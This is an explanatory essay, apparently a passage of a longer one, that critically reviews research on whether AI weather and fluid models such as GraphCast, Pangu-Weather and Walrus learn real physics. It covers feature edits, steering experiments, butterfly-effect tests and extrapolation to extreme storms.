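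Both autoencoders had a feature that matched the position of Typhoon Mangkhut in September 2018, but only the one with learned curves had a feature centred on western Europe that peaked during the June 2019 heatwave. The standard autoencoder's closest match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Cheon concludes that weather features require the more flexible method. The result also illustrates the warning about dictionaries, since a researcher who used only the standard autoencoder might have concluded that SONNY had no feature for European heatwaves.

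### Strengthening a hurricane from the inside

MacMillan and Ouellette then edited the cyclone feature during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021 as the storm began to intensify rapidly. At every forecast step, they multiplied the feature's activity at layer 8 by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They left everything else in the layer unchanged, including the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not reproduce. The multiplication had no effect where the feature was inactive, so the edit acted mainly on the storm.

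Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and smaller factors gave a weaker storm. Except at the largest factor, Ida kept roughly its usual path and died out over land. A factor of 1.5 produced a physically unrealistic runaway storm. A likely reason is feedback, since a stronger storm activates the feature more at the next step, and the edit multiplies this higher value again.

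The researchers also checked whether the edited storms obeyed the balance of forces in a real cyclone. Around the eye, the inward push of the pressure gradient roughly equals the centrifugal force plus the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation:

g × s = v²/r + fv.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, s is the slope of a surface of constant pressure, v is the wind speed around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, and f depends on latitude. At Ida's latitude and 50 kilometres from the eye, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the surface to rise by 5.4 metres per kilometre. At 60 metres per second, it must rise by 7.8 metres per kilometre. A 20 percent stronger wind therefore needs a 42 percent steeper slope, and an edit that raised both by the same percentage would break the balance. For moderate edits, the winds that MacMillan and Ouellette calculated from the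 pressure matched the winds in the forecast.

This is good evidence that the feature affects the forecast strength of storms and does more than add wind to the map, but weaker evidence that it contains a physically consistent concept of a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the balance may instead come from "self repair", in which later parts of the network correct the disturbance. Eight more layers process the activations after the edit at layer 8, and the network could make further corrections at every later forecast step.

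Self-repair is plausible because, in ordinary forecasts, later layers bring small-scale winds and pressures into better agreement. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) extracted a provisional forecast from every layer of GraphCast and two other weather models, Aurora and ArchesWeather. For each layer, they trained a linear map, plus a constant, from its activations to those of the final layer. They then passed the result to the decoder, which turns activations into weather maps. As more layers contributed, the forecasts at scales below about 1,000 kilometres moved closer to geostrophic balance, in which the Coriolis force alone offsets the pressure gradient. Two measures of imbalance fell by about 30 percent. Geostrophic balance doesn't apply near the eye of a hurricane, where the centrifugal force is large.

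To separate the two explanations, researchers could run a control in which they push the activations around Ida by the same amount in a random direction. If the storm also stayed in balance then, the balance would reflect how the rest of GraphCast works and would not be evidence about feature 3243. Even a network that preserves the balance perfectly may not have learned the forces behind it. The Earth's rotation rate never changed in the training data, so GraphCast could have learned the usual relation between wind, pressure and latitude as a fixed pattern.

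The edit also leaves some uncertainty about what the feature encodes. MacMillan and Ouellette worry that an apparent cyclone feature might only detect strong rotation in the air. Strengthening a rotation feature would probably also intensify a hurricane, so the Ida experiment doesn't rule this out. Applying the same edit to rotating storms outside the tropics would be more informative. The researchers never set the feature to zero, so they didn't test whether GraphCast needs it to forecast a hurricane.

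Because the edit was an intervention on GraphCast and not on the weather, it doesn't reveal what would have made the real Ida stronger.

### Removing features from a pollution model

Edits are harder to interpret when nobody knows what a feature encodes. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, studied a version of Aurora that its developers had fine-tuned to forecast air pollution. The team trained a sparse autoencoder for each of 48 layers and ranked the features by each one's largest share of the activations at any single point. They then removed the top ten, one at a time.

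Removing the highest-ranked feature changed surface ozone after 12 hours by 0.84 parts per billion on average, and by as much as 24 at individual locations. It changed nitrogen dioxide by 0.063 on average and by up to 57 locally. The changes formed connected regions, often along coastlines or large wind patterns. The forecast clearly depends on this feature, but removing it altered all the pollutants at once, and the pattern didn't match any chemical process Hu and colleagues could name.

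The effects were so large partly because of how the researchers selected features. They chose the ones that made up the largest part of the activations somewhere on the globe, and removing so much from a network is likely to change its output whatever the features encode. A fairer baseline would be to remove a random component of the same size. It would also help to start with a model whose ordinary forecasts are chemically plausible, since this one sometimes predicts negative concentrations.

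Even after the extra training, the strongest patterns in Aurora's activations mostly resembled geography and weather. Hu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the final stage of training adjusted only a small part of the network, and representations from earlier training are generally hard to displace. The weaker patterns may include features for specific chemical processes, but a search that starts with the strongest patterns is unlikely to find them.

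### Adding a vortex to a fluid model

When researchers already know which quantity they are looking for, they can search for it directly. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) did this with Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how simulated fluids and other physical systems change. They began with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Such a flow can stay smooth or roll up into vortices. Their method has three steps:

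1. Run Walrus on simulations with vortices and on simulations with smooth flow, and record the activations of the last of its 40 blocks.
2. Average the activations within each group and subtract the smooth average from the vortex average. The difference is the "vortex direction".
3. Add or subtract a multiple of this direction at every step of a new forecast, and rescale the activations to their original overall size.

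Subtracting the direction from a flow with two vortices gradually removed the vortices and left a smooth, parallel flow. Fear and colleagues recognise that this alone would be weak evidence. Walrus predicts the change from one frame to the next, so an edit that reduced the predicted changes to zero would also keep an initially smooth flow smooth. They therefore also added the direction to a smooth flow. A small multiple produced slight rotation, and a larger multiple produced well-formed vortices.

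The same procedure gave a direction for diffusion, the spreading of a dissolved substance through the fluid. The researchers compared simulations with the same viscosity but a 50-fold difference in diffusion. Adding the direction blurred the boundary between the fluid layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. They also found a "speed" direction by comparing identical simulations sampled at different time intervals. Adding this direction made a vortex form earlier. That may be less remarkable than it seems, because any edit that enlarges the predicted change per frame will make a simulation run faster.

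Fear and colleagues then applied the directions from shear flow to other systems. The vortex direction strengthened convection in a fluid heated from below. In a simulation of colliding gases, it produced more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where vortices are expected. The speed direction made the shock fronts advance faster. Most surprisingly, the vortex direction turned small drifting spots into spirals in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where no fluid moves.

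The paper concludes that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of "rotation" that applies across different kinds of physics, and that the results increase confidence that such models learn "genuine physical principles rather than superficial correlations". The chemical spirals count against the second conclusion, because a spiral in a chemical reaction and a vortex in a fluid look similar but arise from different laws. A direction that produces both is more likely to encode a shape than a law of fluid motion.

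The researchers leave open how Walrus produces a vortex in a smooth flow. It might add a realistic disturbance and then correctly simulate its growth, or it might simulate a different but consistent physics. It might also be "cosmetically shifting the output to look more like the target concept".

The cosmetic explanation is hard to dismiss because Fear and colleagues edited the last block, so only the decoder processes the change before it reaches the output. Within a single step, the edit is rather like adding a pattern directly to the predicted flow. But Walrus receives the altered flow as input for the next step, and all 40 blocks then process it, so a small artificial swirl might grow into a full vortex through dynamics the network has learned. The experiments offer some support for this account, since flows already close to forming vortices needed only a small edit, whereas those far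 from it needed a large one, which distorted the pressure and velocity fields.

The vortex direction is evidently in part a map of particular positions rather than a general concept. Its original form has separate values for each position in the simulation. When the researchers subtracted this form from a smooth flow, highs replaced lows in the pressure field, although removing rotation should have flattened it. We would expect this inversion from subtracting a map with highs and lows at particular places. When they averaged the direction over all positions, the inversion disappeared and the results looked more natural, but the vortices were smaller and less well formed, even with a stronger edit. The averaged version can't encode a vortex at a particular place, so its success is better evidence for a general concept.

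Two further tests would help settle the question. In an incompressible fluid like this one, the velocities at any moment determine the pressure differences, so researchers could calculate the pressure that the edited velocities require and compare it with the pressure Walrus predicts, much as MacMillan and Ouellette did for Ida. They could also stop the edit once a vortex begins to form, then continue the forecast with both Walrus and an ordinary physics simulator. If the two forecasts agreed, Walrus would be simulating the vortex correctly from that point on, even though the initial push was artificial.

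Fear and colleagues instead judged physical consistency mainly from images, which can be misleading. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, a separate study of Walrus, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) found no visible errors in the model's one-step forecasts of shear flow, but a breakdown by scale showed too little energy in medium-sized structures and too much in small ones.

### A search for enstrophy in the same model

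Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also looked for physical variables in Walrus, but did not start from two contrasting groups of simulations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle block and obtained 22,528 features. They chose which to examine by comparing them with enstrophy, the squared rotation rate summed over the whole fluid. In one reference simulation, they summed each feature's activity over all positions and compared how this total and enstrophy changed over time. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, where 1 would mean that both series put the time steps in the same order.

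Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then randomly shuffled the time steps of the enstrophy series 100 times to see what correlations arise by chance. Only 1 percent of the correlations with the shuffled series exceeded 0.30, compared with about 10 percent in the real data (6 percent according to another figure in the same paper). They conclude that a correlation with enstrophy does little to single out the features that matter.

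The shuffling test was probably too lenient as well. Nothing drives this flow from outside, so its enstrophy falls steadily as friction wears the vortices down. Any feature that fades as the flow becomes smoother will correlate strongly with enstrophy, whatever it encodes. Shuffling destroys the steady decline, so any shared trend looks significant. A stricter test would compare the feature with enstrophy from other simulations, which also declines. The correlation of 0.85 would be convincing only if it clearly exceeded those correlations.

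Maps of the features were similarly inconclusive. Early in two simulations with different viscosities, the same features were active in the same parts of the flow, such as the bands between the sliding layers. Later the simulations no longer matched, and features that had followed a recognisable structure often became scattered or moved elsewhere. In a third simulation, even the best-ranked features showed no coherent pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether this instability comes from Walrus or from their method, which examined only one block with one autoencoder.

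Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's results are compatible with the steering experiments. They studied the middle of the network, while Fear and colleagues edited the last block, just before the model outputs its forecast. A direction for vortices could also combine many features, even if no single feature reliably follows enstrophy. But the results weaken the idea that Walrus contains a neat set of features that each match a physical variable. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also made no edits, so even the best feature they found may play no role in the forecasts.

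### Similar representations in different weather models

Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, report that different weather models represent the atmosphere in similar ways. Such similarity between networks with different designs might suggest that they have learned something real about the atmosphere. The researchers measured whether atmospheric states with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. The individual activations don't have to match, so the measure works for networks of different sizes.

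*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a score of 0 on such measures corresponds to random noise and 1 to complete agreement. In slides for a talk, Craig and colleagues give preliminary scores of about 0.95 between versions of GraphCast. Between GraphCast and Aurora, scores ranged from about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes to 0.8 in the tropics. These are high by the standards of other fields, as the slides list scores of only 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision models.

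Part of the agreement may come from the input. GraphCast and Aurora both receive temperature, wind and pressure, so two situations that look alike in the data will tend to have similar activations within each model, even before training. Comparing untrained versions, or the raw weather maps, would show how much similarity training added. The score for language and vision models is a poor baseline because those models receive different kinds of data.

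Craig and colleagues also propose an explanation of how the models work. They treat the activations at each grid point as the position of a particle, which moves from layer to layer towards the minimum of a learned quantity resembling energy. If this is right, the early layers should make the largest changes, and these should affect the broadest weather patterns. In GraphCast and Aurora, the early layers do make broad changes and the later ones adjust finer detail.

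Beylich and colleagues, from the same group, confirmed this order in all three of their models. They also found that much of the forecast is present before the main layers run. When they skipped those layers and connected the encoder, which turns weather maps into activations, to the decoder through a trained mapping, GraphCast's error for most variables was 30 to 70 percent of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. The resulting weather maps showed the large waves in the upper atmosphere moving downstream. Across the models, pressure patterns were accurate early, while humidity improved most towards the end.

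Training to reduce prediction error could by itself lead different networks to this order, so the energy hypothesis isn't needed to explain it. Beylich and colleagues point out that most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so a model can reduce its error most by getting the broad patterns right first. Like other probes, the trained maps show only what someone could extract from a layer, because the network itself never produces a forecast there.

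Agreement between models is even weaker evidence about causes, because models trained on the same weather records can share the same mistakes. For example, networks trained on the same record as Models A and B might have almost identical activations and still all be wrong about the effect of setting X.

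## Experiments that treat a weather model as the atmosphere

Researchers can also test directly how a weather model responds to an intervention. They change its input weather, or add a small push at every step, and then run the model forward. The network stays the same, unlike in the edits to GraphCast's internal features. Nobody can repeat such an experiment on the real atmosphere, so researchers compare the response with established theory or with a physics-based model, which calculates the weather from equations for air, heat and moisture. Physics-based models are an imperfect reference because most only approximate the effects of clouds smaller than their grid cells.

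Learned models forecast naturally occurring weather very well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found that, for about 90 percent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did.

### Four tests of Pangu-Weather

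*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) reports experiments on Pangu-Weather, an early transformer-based weather model from Huawei. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather receives a single snapshot, so changing its input can't create the mismatch between two snapshots that might distort GraphCast's forecasts.

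Each experiment started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network would normally change this average at the first step, so Hakim and Masanam calculated that change once and subtracted it at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + f

Here N is the network's forecast and f is an optional push. Without a disturbance or a push, the average never changes, so any change after a disturbance is a response to it.

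Hakim and Masanam expected the network to fail because nothing in its training prevents a local disturbance from changing the forecast everywhere at once. In the atmosphere, such a disturbance spreads at a limited speed.

One test concerned the balance between wind and pressure. The researchers created an area of low pressure about 5.5 kilometres above the North Pacific by lowering a surface of constant pressure by 100 metres. They left the winds and temperatures at their averages. Real lows outside the tropics have winds circling them, so this state doesn't occur in the training data. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, its speed was 10 metres per second and it had begun to turn clockwise. By six hours, the wind blew nearly parallel to the pressure contours, close to geostrophic balance, and the low was only 58 metres deep. The timing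 is plausible, because the Coriolis force at this latitude turns freely moving air through a right angle in 4.7 hours. When the researchers put the same low on the equator, where the horizontal Coriolis force vanishes, the air flowed straight towards its centre and turned much more slowly.

In a second test, they placed a disturbance in the winter jet stream near Japan. A cyclone formed to its east within two days, and by the fourth day a train of waves had reached western North America. The same disturbance in summer produced much weaker cyclones. In a third test, they added weak lows to the tropical Atlantic. Those shallower than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) did not intensify, while deeper ones rapidly became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all water vapour, a low that had previously intensified died away.

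In the fourth test, the push f warmed the air near Indonesia by 0.1 degrees a day. Winds near the surface converged along the equator, with rotating flows to the north and south, as a classical theory of tropical heating predicts. Over 20 days, waves spread into both hemispheres.

These experiments are interventions because the researchers set the state regardless of how the weather would normally produce it. In the training data, lows occur with their winds and moisture. A network could forecast real weather well by learning this pattern, and training would not penalise it for responding unrealistically to a low without winds. Pangu-Weather's realistic response therefore adds evidence beyond what forecast skill alone can provide.

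The heating test is a law-changing intervention, since it adds a term to the equation for temperature. But the researchers add the heat between steps, so the network only receives a series of slightly warmer states. This method works for any change to the law that amounts to adding a known quantity to the state, but it would not work for a faster rotation of the Earth, which changes what happens during the step.

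The tests support a limited conclusion. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies but didn't run the same tests on a physics-based model. Some of the correct results may also have had close precedents in the training data. During El Niño, for example, tropical rainfall shifts and releases heat in new places, which changes the weather far away. The dry hurricane result is ambiguous too, because a network that had only associated dry air with an absence of storms would produce the same result. The winds that gradually turned around a low are harder to explain this way.

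### State-setting close to the training data

Other researchers start from real weather and calculate which small changes would affect the outcome most. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues did this in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. They ran a version of FourCastNet for 36 hours in six-hour steps, then calculated how the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay would respond to a tiny change in each input at each location. An earlier study had made the same calculation with a physics-based model.

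Both models were most sensitive to a narrow band of moist air stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal, and their patterns for temperature and wind were also similar. The researchers then made the changes that should strengthen the storm, limiting them to about 1 degree and 1 metre per second, roughly the uncertainty in measurements. Kinetic energy, which exceeded 200 m²/s² in the storm, rose by up to 70 m²/s² in places. Reversing the changes weakened the storm by about as much, and moving them 20 degrees west had almost no effect.

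However, the network's forecast also depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know no physical reason why it should. Pressure at sea level responded less than in the physics-based model. The network also relied heavily on the heights of pressure surfaces, which partly masked the influence of other variables. This is probably because these heights and air temperature are closely linked in the data, so a network can take much of the same information from either. As with the two identical inputs in Model A, the training data then don't determine how much weight each should get. The two models were compared by eye because they use different variables and grids. Xynthia was also in the training data, although it made up only 0.01 percent of the samples.

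In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use sensitivities of this kind to search for disasters that could have happened. When they made small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022), their weather model produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Such a search finds the inputs a model responds to most strongly, and some of those responses may be wrong. Running the altered initial conditions in an independent physics-based model would help show whether the storm is plausible.

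Learned models fail a test with much smaller changes. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors grow very quickly in rain clouds and thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows, so each improvement in measurement adds less forecasting time than the last, and useful forecasts can't extend much beyond two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. It is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which an error might double every day whatever its size, so that halving the initial error would always add a day to the forecast, without limit.

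In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) made five versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They ran six learned models from each version and compared them with ICON, a German physics-based model. They measured the spread among each model's five forecasts as the sum of the variances of the east–west and north–south winds.

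In ICON's most detailed version, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, it grew slowly from the start or shrank at first. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some faster growth, but Selz and Craig trace it to numerical noise, probably from rounding on graphics processors. When they switched to ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread fell to about a fifth of its previous size. Early growth in ICON was concentrated in areas of rain, a pattern that none of the learned models reproduced.

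The researchers also varied the size of the initial differences. By their measure, ICON's forecasts approached a limit of 12 to 13 days, while Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit. When the differences were as large as those in ordinary forecasts, learned and physics-based models behaved much more alike, as Selz and Craig (2023) had already found for Pangu-Weather.

The test used only one starting date. Its altered states are almost identical to real weather, so unfamiliar conditions don't explain the failure. The earlier argument that a forecaster can predict the result of setting a state assumes that the data contain the whole state, but weather records omit individual clouds, and their errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in this test. Selz and Craig see no sign that the failure harms everyday forecasts, whose initial errors are too large for the butterfly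 effect to matter much. But a scientist who used Pangu-Weather to find the limits of predictability would get the wrong answer.

### Why small errors grow too slowly

Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data together with the loss. Many true states of the atmosphere are compatible with each recorded state, and a squared-error loss is lowest when the model forecasts the average of what follows from them. Two almost identical records should then lead to almost identical forecasts. Coarse resolution in the forecasting model can't fully explain the missing effect, because small errors still grew quickly in ICON on an 80-kilometre grid, where its forecasts were about as smooth as those of most learned models.

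Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that the models lack the butterfly effect mainly because their training data are coarse and omit fast, small-scale processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, by training networks with the same design and squared-error loss on different versions of the data. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step had rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect. Those trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals did not, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately.

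The experiment shows that a squared-error loss doesn't always remove the butterfly effect, but it is weaker evidence that the loss is harmless in weather models. When the data contain every variable of Lorenz 96, the current state determines the next one, so there is only one possible outcome. Weather records leave several outcomes possible, and the loss favors their average. Diffusion models such as GenCast are better evidence, because they generate individual outcomes instead of an average and still don't reproduce the effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found the effect missing in networks trained on output from a simple climate simulator. That output contains no measurement errors, so such errors can't be the only reason the effect is missing.

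They then compared Pangu-Weather's four networks, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the one-hour network, small errors grew rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96. The one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, and the fastest growth wasn't always where it rained. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call its behaviour only "butterfly-like".

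If their explanation is right, a developer who chose between the Pangu-Weather networks by forecast error would pick the less physical one, the 24-hour network. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small clouds on large weather patterns without learning how errors in those clouds spread. In the orbit experiments, the pressure to predict well also favoured fitting ellipses over computing forces.

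The same study shows that predictive training doesn't depend on the direction of causation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reversed the training pairs so that a network learned to predict yesterday's weather from today's. On ERA5, its predictions were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for an identical network trained forwards. Today's weather is good evidence about yesterday's, even though it didn't cause it. If a researcher deepened a low in today's weather, the reversed network would predict a different yesterday, although no intervention today could change yesterday's weather. The forward network has events in the right order because its designers chose that order.

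### Noise and balance in ordinary forecasts

Researchers can also check, without disturbing a model, whether its ordinary forecasts obey known physical relations between variables. Passing is weak evidence that the model has learned a mechanism, since a network can reproduce these relations as statistical patterns. A failure is more informative, especially when a physics-based model passes the same check.

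*A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) examined GenCast forecasts from throughout 2021. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about the study, the spread among forecasts grew realistically in most respects at scales down to about 400 kilometres. At smaller scales, wind energy rose during the forecast, whereas it fell in ECMWF's physics-based models. The rotating part of the wind and the part that flows together or apart also became equally strong, as they would in random noise. The researchers found similar noise in other versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble model.

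Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four learned weather models on a single starting date, with 50 forecasts from each. GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which use random numbers to generate a range of forecasts, accumulated energy at small scales. The researchers suggest that this happens because the numbers are drawn independently at each location. FourCastNet 3, whose random numbers are related at neighbouring locations, showed no consistent gain or loss. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a neural network with a conventional fluid solver, lost energy, as ECMWF's physics-based model did, but had too little energy at small scales.

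Chen and colleagues interpret the loss of energy in the physics-based model as a transfer to larger scales, while the post attributes it to dissipation, in which friction turns motion into heat. Either process could explain a loss but not a gain, and the measurements can't distinguish between them because they show only the net change in energy at each scale.

These results complicate the idea that blurring is the main problem. The designers of GenCast and AIFS-ENS avoided an ordinary squared-error loss partly to reduce blurring. Their models have a realistic amount of small-scale energy, but part of that energy is noise.

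Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, compared a Norwegian model called Bris with a physics-based model on the same 2.5-kilometre grid during Poly, a storm that struck the Netherlands in July 2023. In a six-hour forecast, Bris placed the storm's centre within 17 kilometres of its position in the analysis, the best estimate of the actual weather, and the physics-based model placed it within 14. But the strongest wind in Bris was 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.1 in the physics-based model and 26.4 in the analysis.

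Away from the storm's centre, winds in Bris departed much further from geostrophic balance than those in the physics-based model, and the departures grew during the forecast. When the researchers averaged the fields over blocks of 13 by 13 grid points, the departures fell close to the normal level, so fine-scale noise was the main cause. Geostrophic balance depends on differences between neighbouring points, which makes it very sensitive to such noise even when each value is nearly right.

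Near the centre, where the centrifugal force also matters, the result was the opposite. After the researchers smoothed the pressure field, most winds in Bris were within 5 metres per second of exact balance, while departures in the physics-based model and the analysis reached 15 metres per second. A moving, changing storm shouldn't be in exact balance, so smaller departures don't make Bris more realistic. The right standard is the size of the departures in the real storm. Bris also made the storm's winds too weak, which would tend to reduce its departures.

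In hurricane studies, AI models similarly reproduce broad patterns better than the details of a storm's core. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a test of Pangu-Weather and Aurora on about 200 storms. Both predicted the tracks well, but their winds departed from balance near the storm centres, and the inner cores tended to be too large. *Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) examines these two models along with GraphCast and FourCastNet. Track errors averaged less than 200 kilometres after four days, and the storms had realistic warm cores and air flowing in near the surface, but the strongest winds were consistently too weak.

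Flawed data explain part of this weakness, because ERA5 underestimates the winds in tropical cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and FGN still produced winds close to ERA5's after further training on ECMWF analyses with stronger winds. But an earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, underestimated even ERA5's peak winds at short and medium range, and the flaws in ERA5 can't explain that shortfall. Averaging over outcomes isn't an obvious explanation either, because GenCast doesn't use an ordinary squared-error forecast.

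GenCast and FGN did better on the relation between wind and pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences in overall strength, both models reproduced how the two vary together in the ECMWF analyses. But for a series of storms over Britain in February 2020, *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* reports that errors in physically linked variables were less closely related in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in a physics-based model. Forecast storms can therefore look coherent on average even when an error in one variable doesn't come with the expected error in another.

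### State-setting outside the training data

A network that has learned the laws of motion should be able to forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, because the same laws apply. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a version of FourCastNet on data that excluded tropical cyclones stronger than Category 2. Given the early stages of much stronger storms, this version failed to forecast them, while a version trained on the complete data succeeded.

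This is better evidence about extrapolation than an ordinary comparison with a physics-based model, because coarse resolution or smoothing by the loss would affect both versions of FourCastNet. Neither can explain the difference on its own, so the missing storms must contribute to it. Cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a global average could easily conceal such a failure.

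The balance of forces in a hurricane shows how extrapolation can go wrong. At Ida's latitude and 50 kilometres from the eye, winds of 35 and 45 metres per second require the pressure surface to rise by 2.7 and 4.4 metres per kilometre. A network could fit these weaker storms fairly well with a straight line. At 70 metres per second, the strength of a Category 5 storm, that line would give 8.7 metres per kilometre, but the balance of forces requires 10.5. Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that what FourCastNet learned from weaker storms wasn't enough for stronger ones, but it doesn't show that the model made this particular mistake.

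Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that weather models can learn about events new to one region from similar events elsewhere, an effect they call "translocation". For example, a model with no strong Atlantic storms in its training data might learn about them from Pacific storms. Successfully forecasting a local record is therefore weaker evidence of extrapolation than successfully forecasting an event with no precedent anywhere in the training data.

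Natural extremes give a less controlled version of the same test. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Zhang and others in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

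The strong results for FGN in 2025 don't contradict this. Its test storms came from years outside the training data, but the training data included many other intense cyclones. The results are evidence against a general weakness at extremes, as Chalumeau and colleagues argue, but they don't show whether FGN could have forecast such storms if it had been trained only on weaker ones.

Hakim and Masanam's successes also fit this pattern. Their starting states were artificial, but the hurricanes and cyclones that grew from them resembled storms in the training data. The low that started without winds did depart from familiar weather, but it was modest in size and quickly returned to an ordinary balance. Networks seem able to handle some unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, but strong storms can require values that the training data never contained.

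### Changing the law

A change in the climate can be even harder to test, because it may alter the rule that turns one day's weather into the next. More carbon dioxide, for example, changes how air absorbs and emits heat, and a weather model without a carbon dioxide input can't represent this directly. Warmer seas are easier to test if the model takes sea temperature as an input. If it doesn't, a researcher can warm the air at the start of the forecast, but the model has no input to show that the sea below will keep supplying extra heat.

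Adding carbon dioxide as an input would not solve the problem if the training data came only from recent decades. Between 1979 and 2017, the period of Pangu-Weather's training data, carbon dioxide rose from about 337 to 407 parts per million. Its warming influence grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so this rise had about 27 percent of the effect of a doubling. The seas also warmed. A network could fit the record about equally well by linking gradual changes in the weather to carbon dioxide, sea temperature or the passing years. These explanations would give different forecasts in an experiment that doubled carbon dioxide but held the seas at their present temperature.

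Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned climate models can closely reproduce important statistics of the simulations they were trained on. This supports the claim that the models can predict a familiar climate. They also cite simplified learned models that failed to reproduce the response to an outside forcing when the models left out some of the variables that describe the system's state. They warn that the loss of small-scale processes from the training data probably matters most for long-term climate models.

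Researchers could use Hakim and Masanam's method to test part of the response to carbon dioxide by calculating the extra heating with a conventional physics program and adding it between the network's steps. Doubling carbon dioxide initially traps about 4 watts per square metre. If all of that heat went into the air, it would warm the air by 0.03 degrees a day, less than the tropical heating to which Pangu-Weather responded realistically. The test would show how the model's winds and storms respond to the heating over days or weeks, but not whether the network could calculate the heating itself or how the seas would warm over decades.
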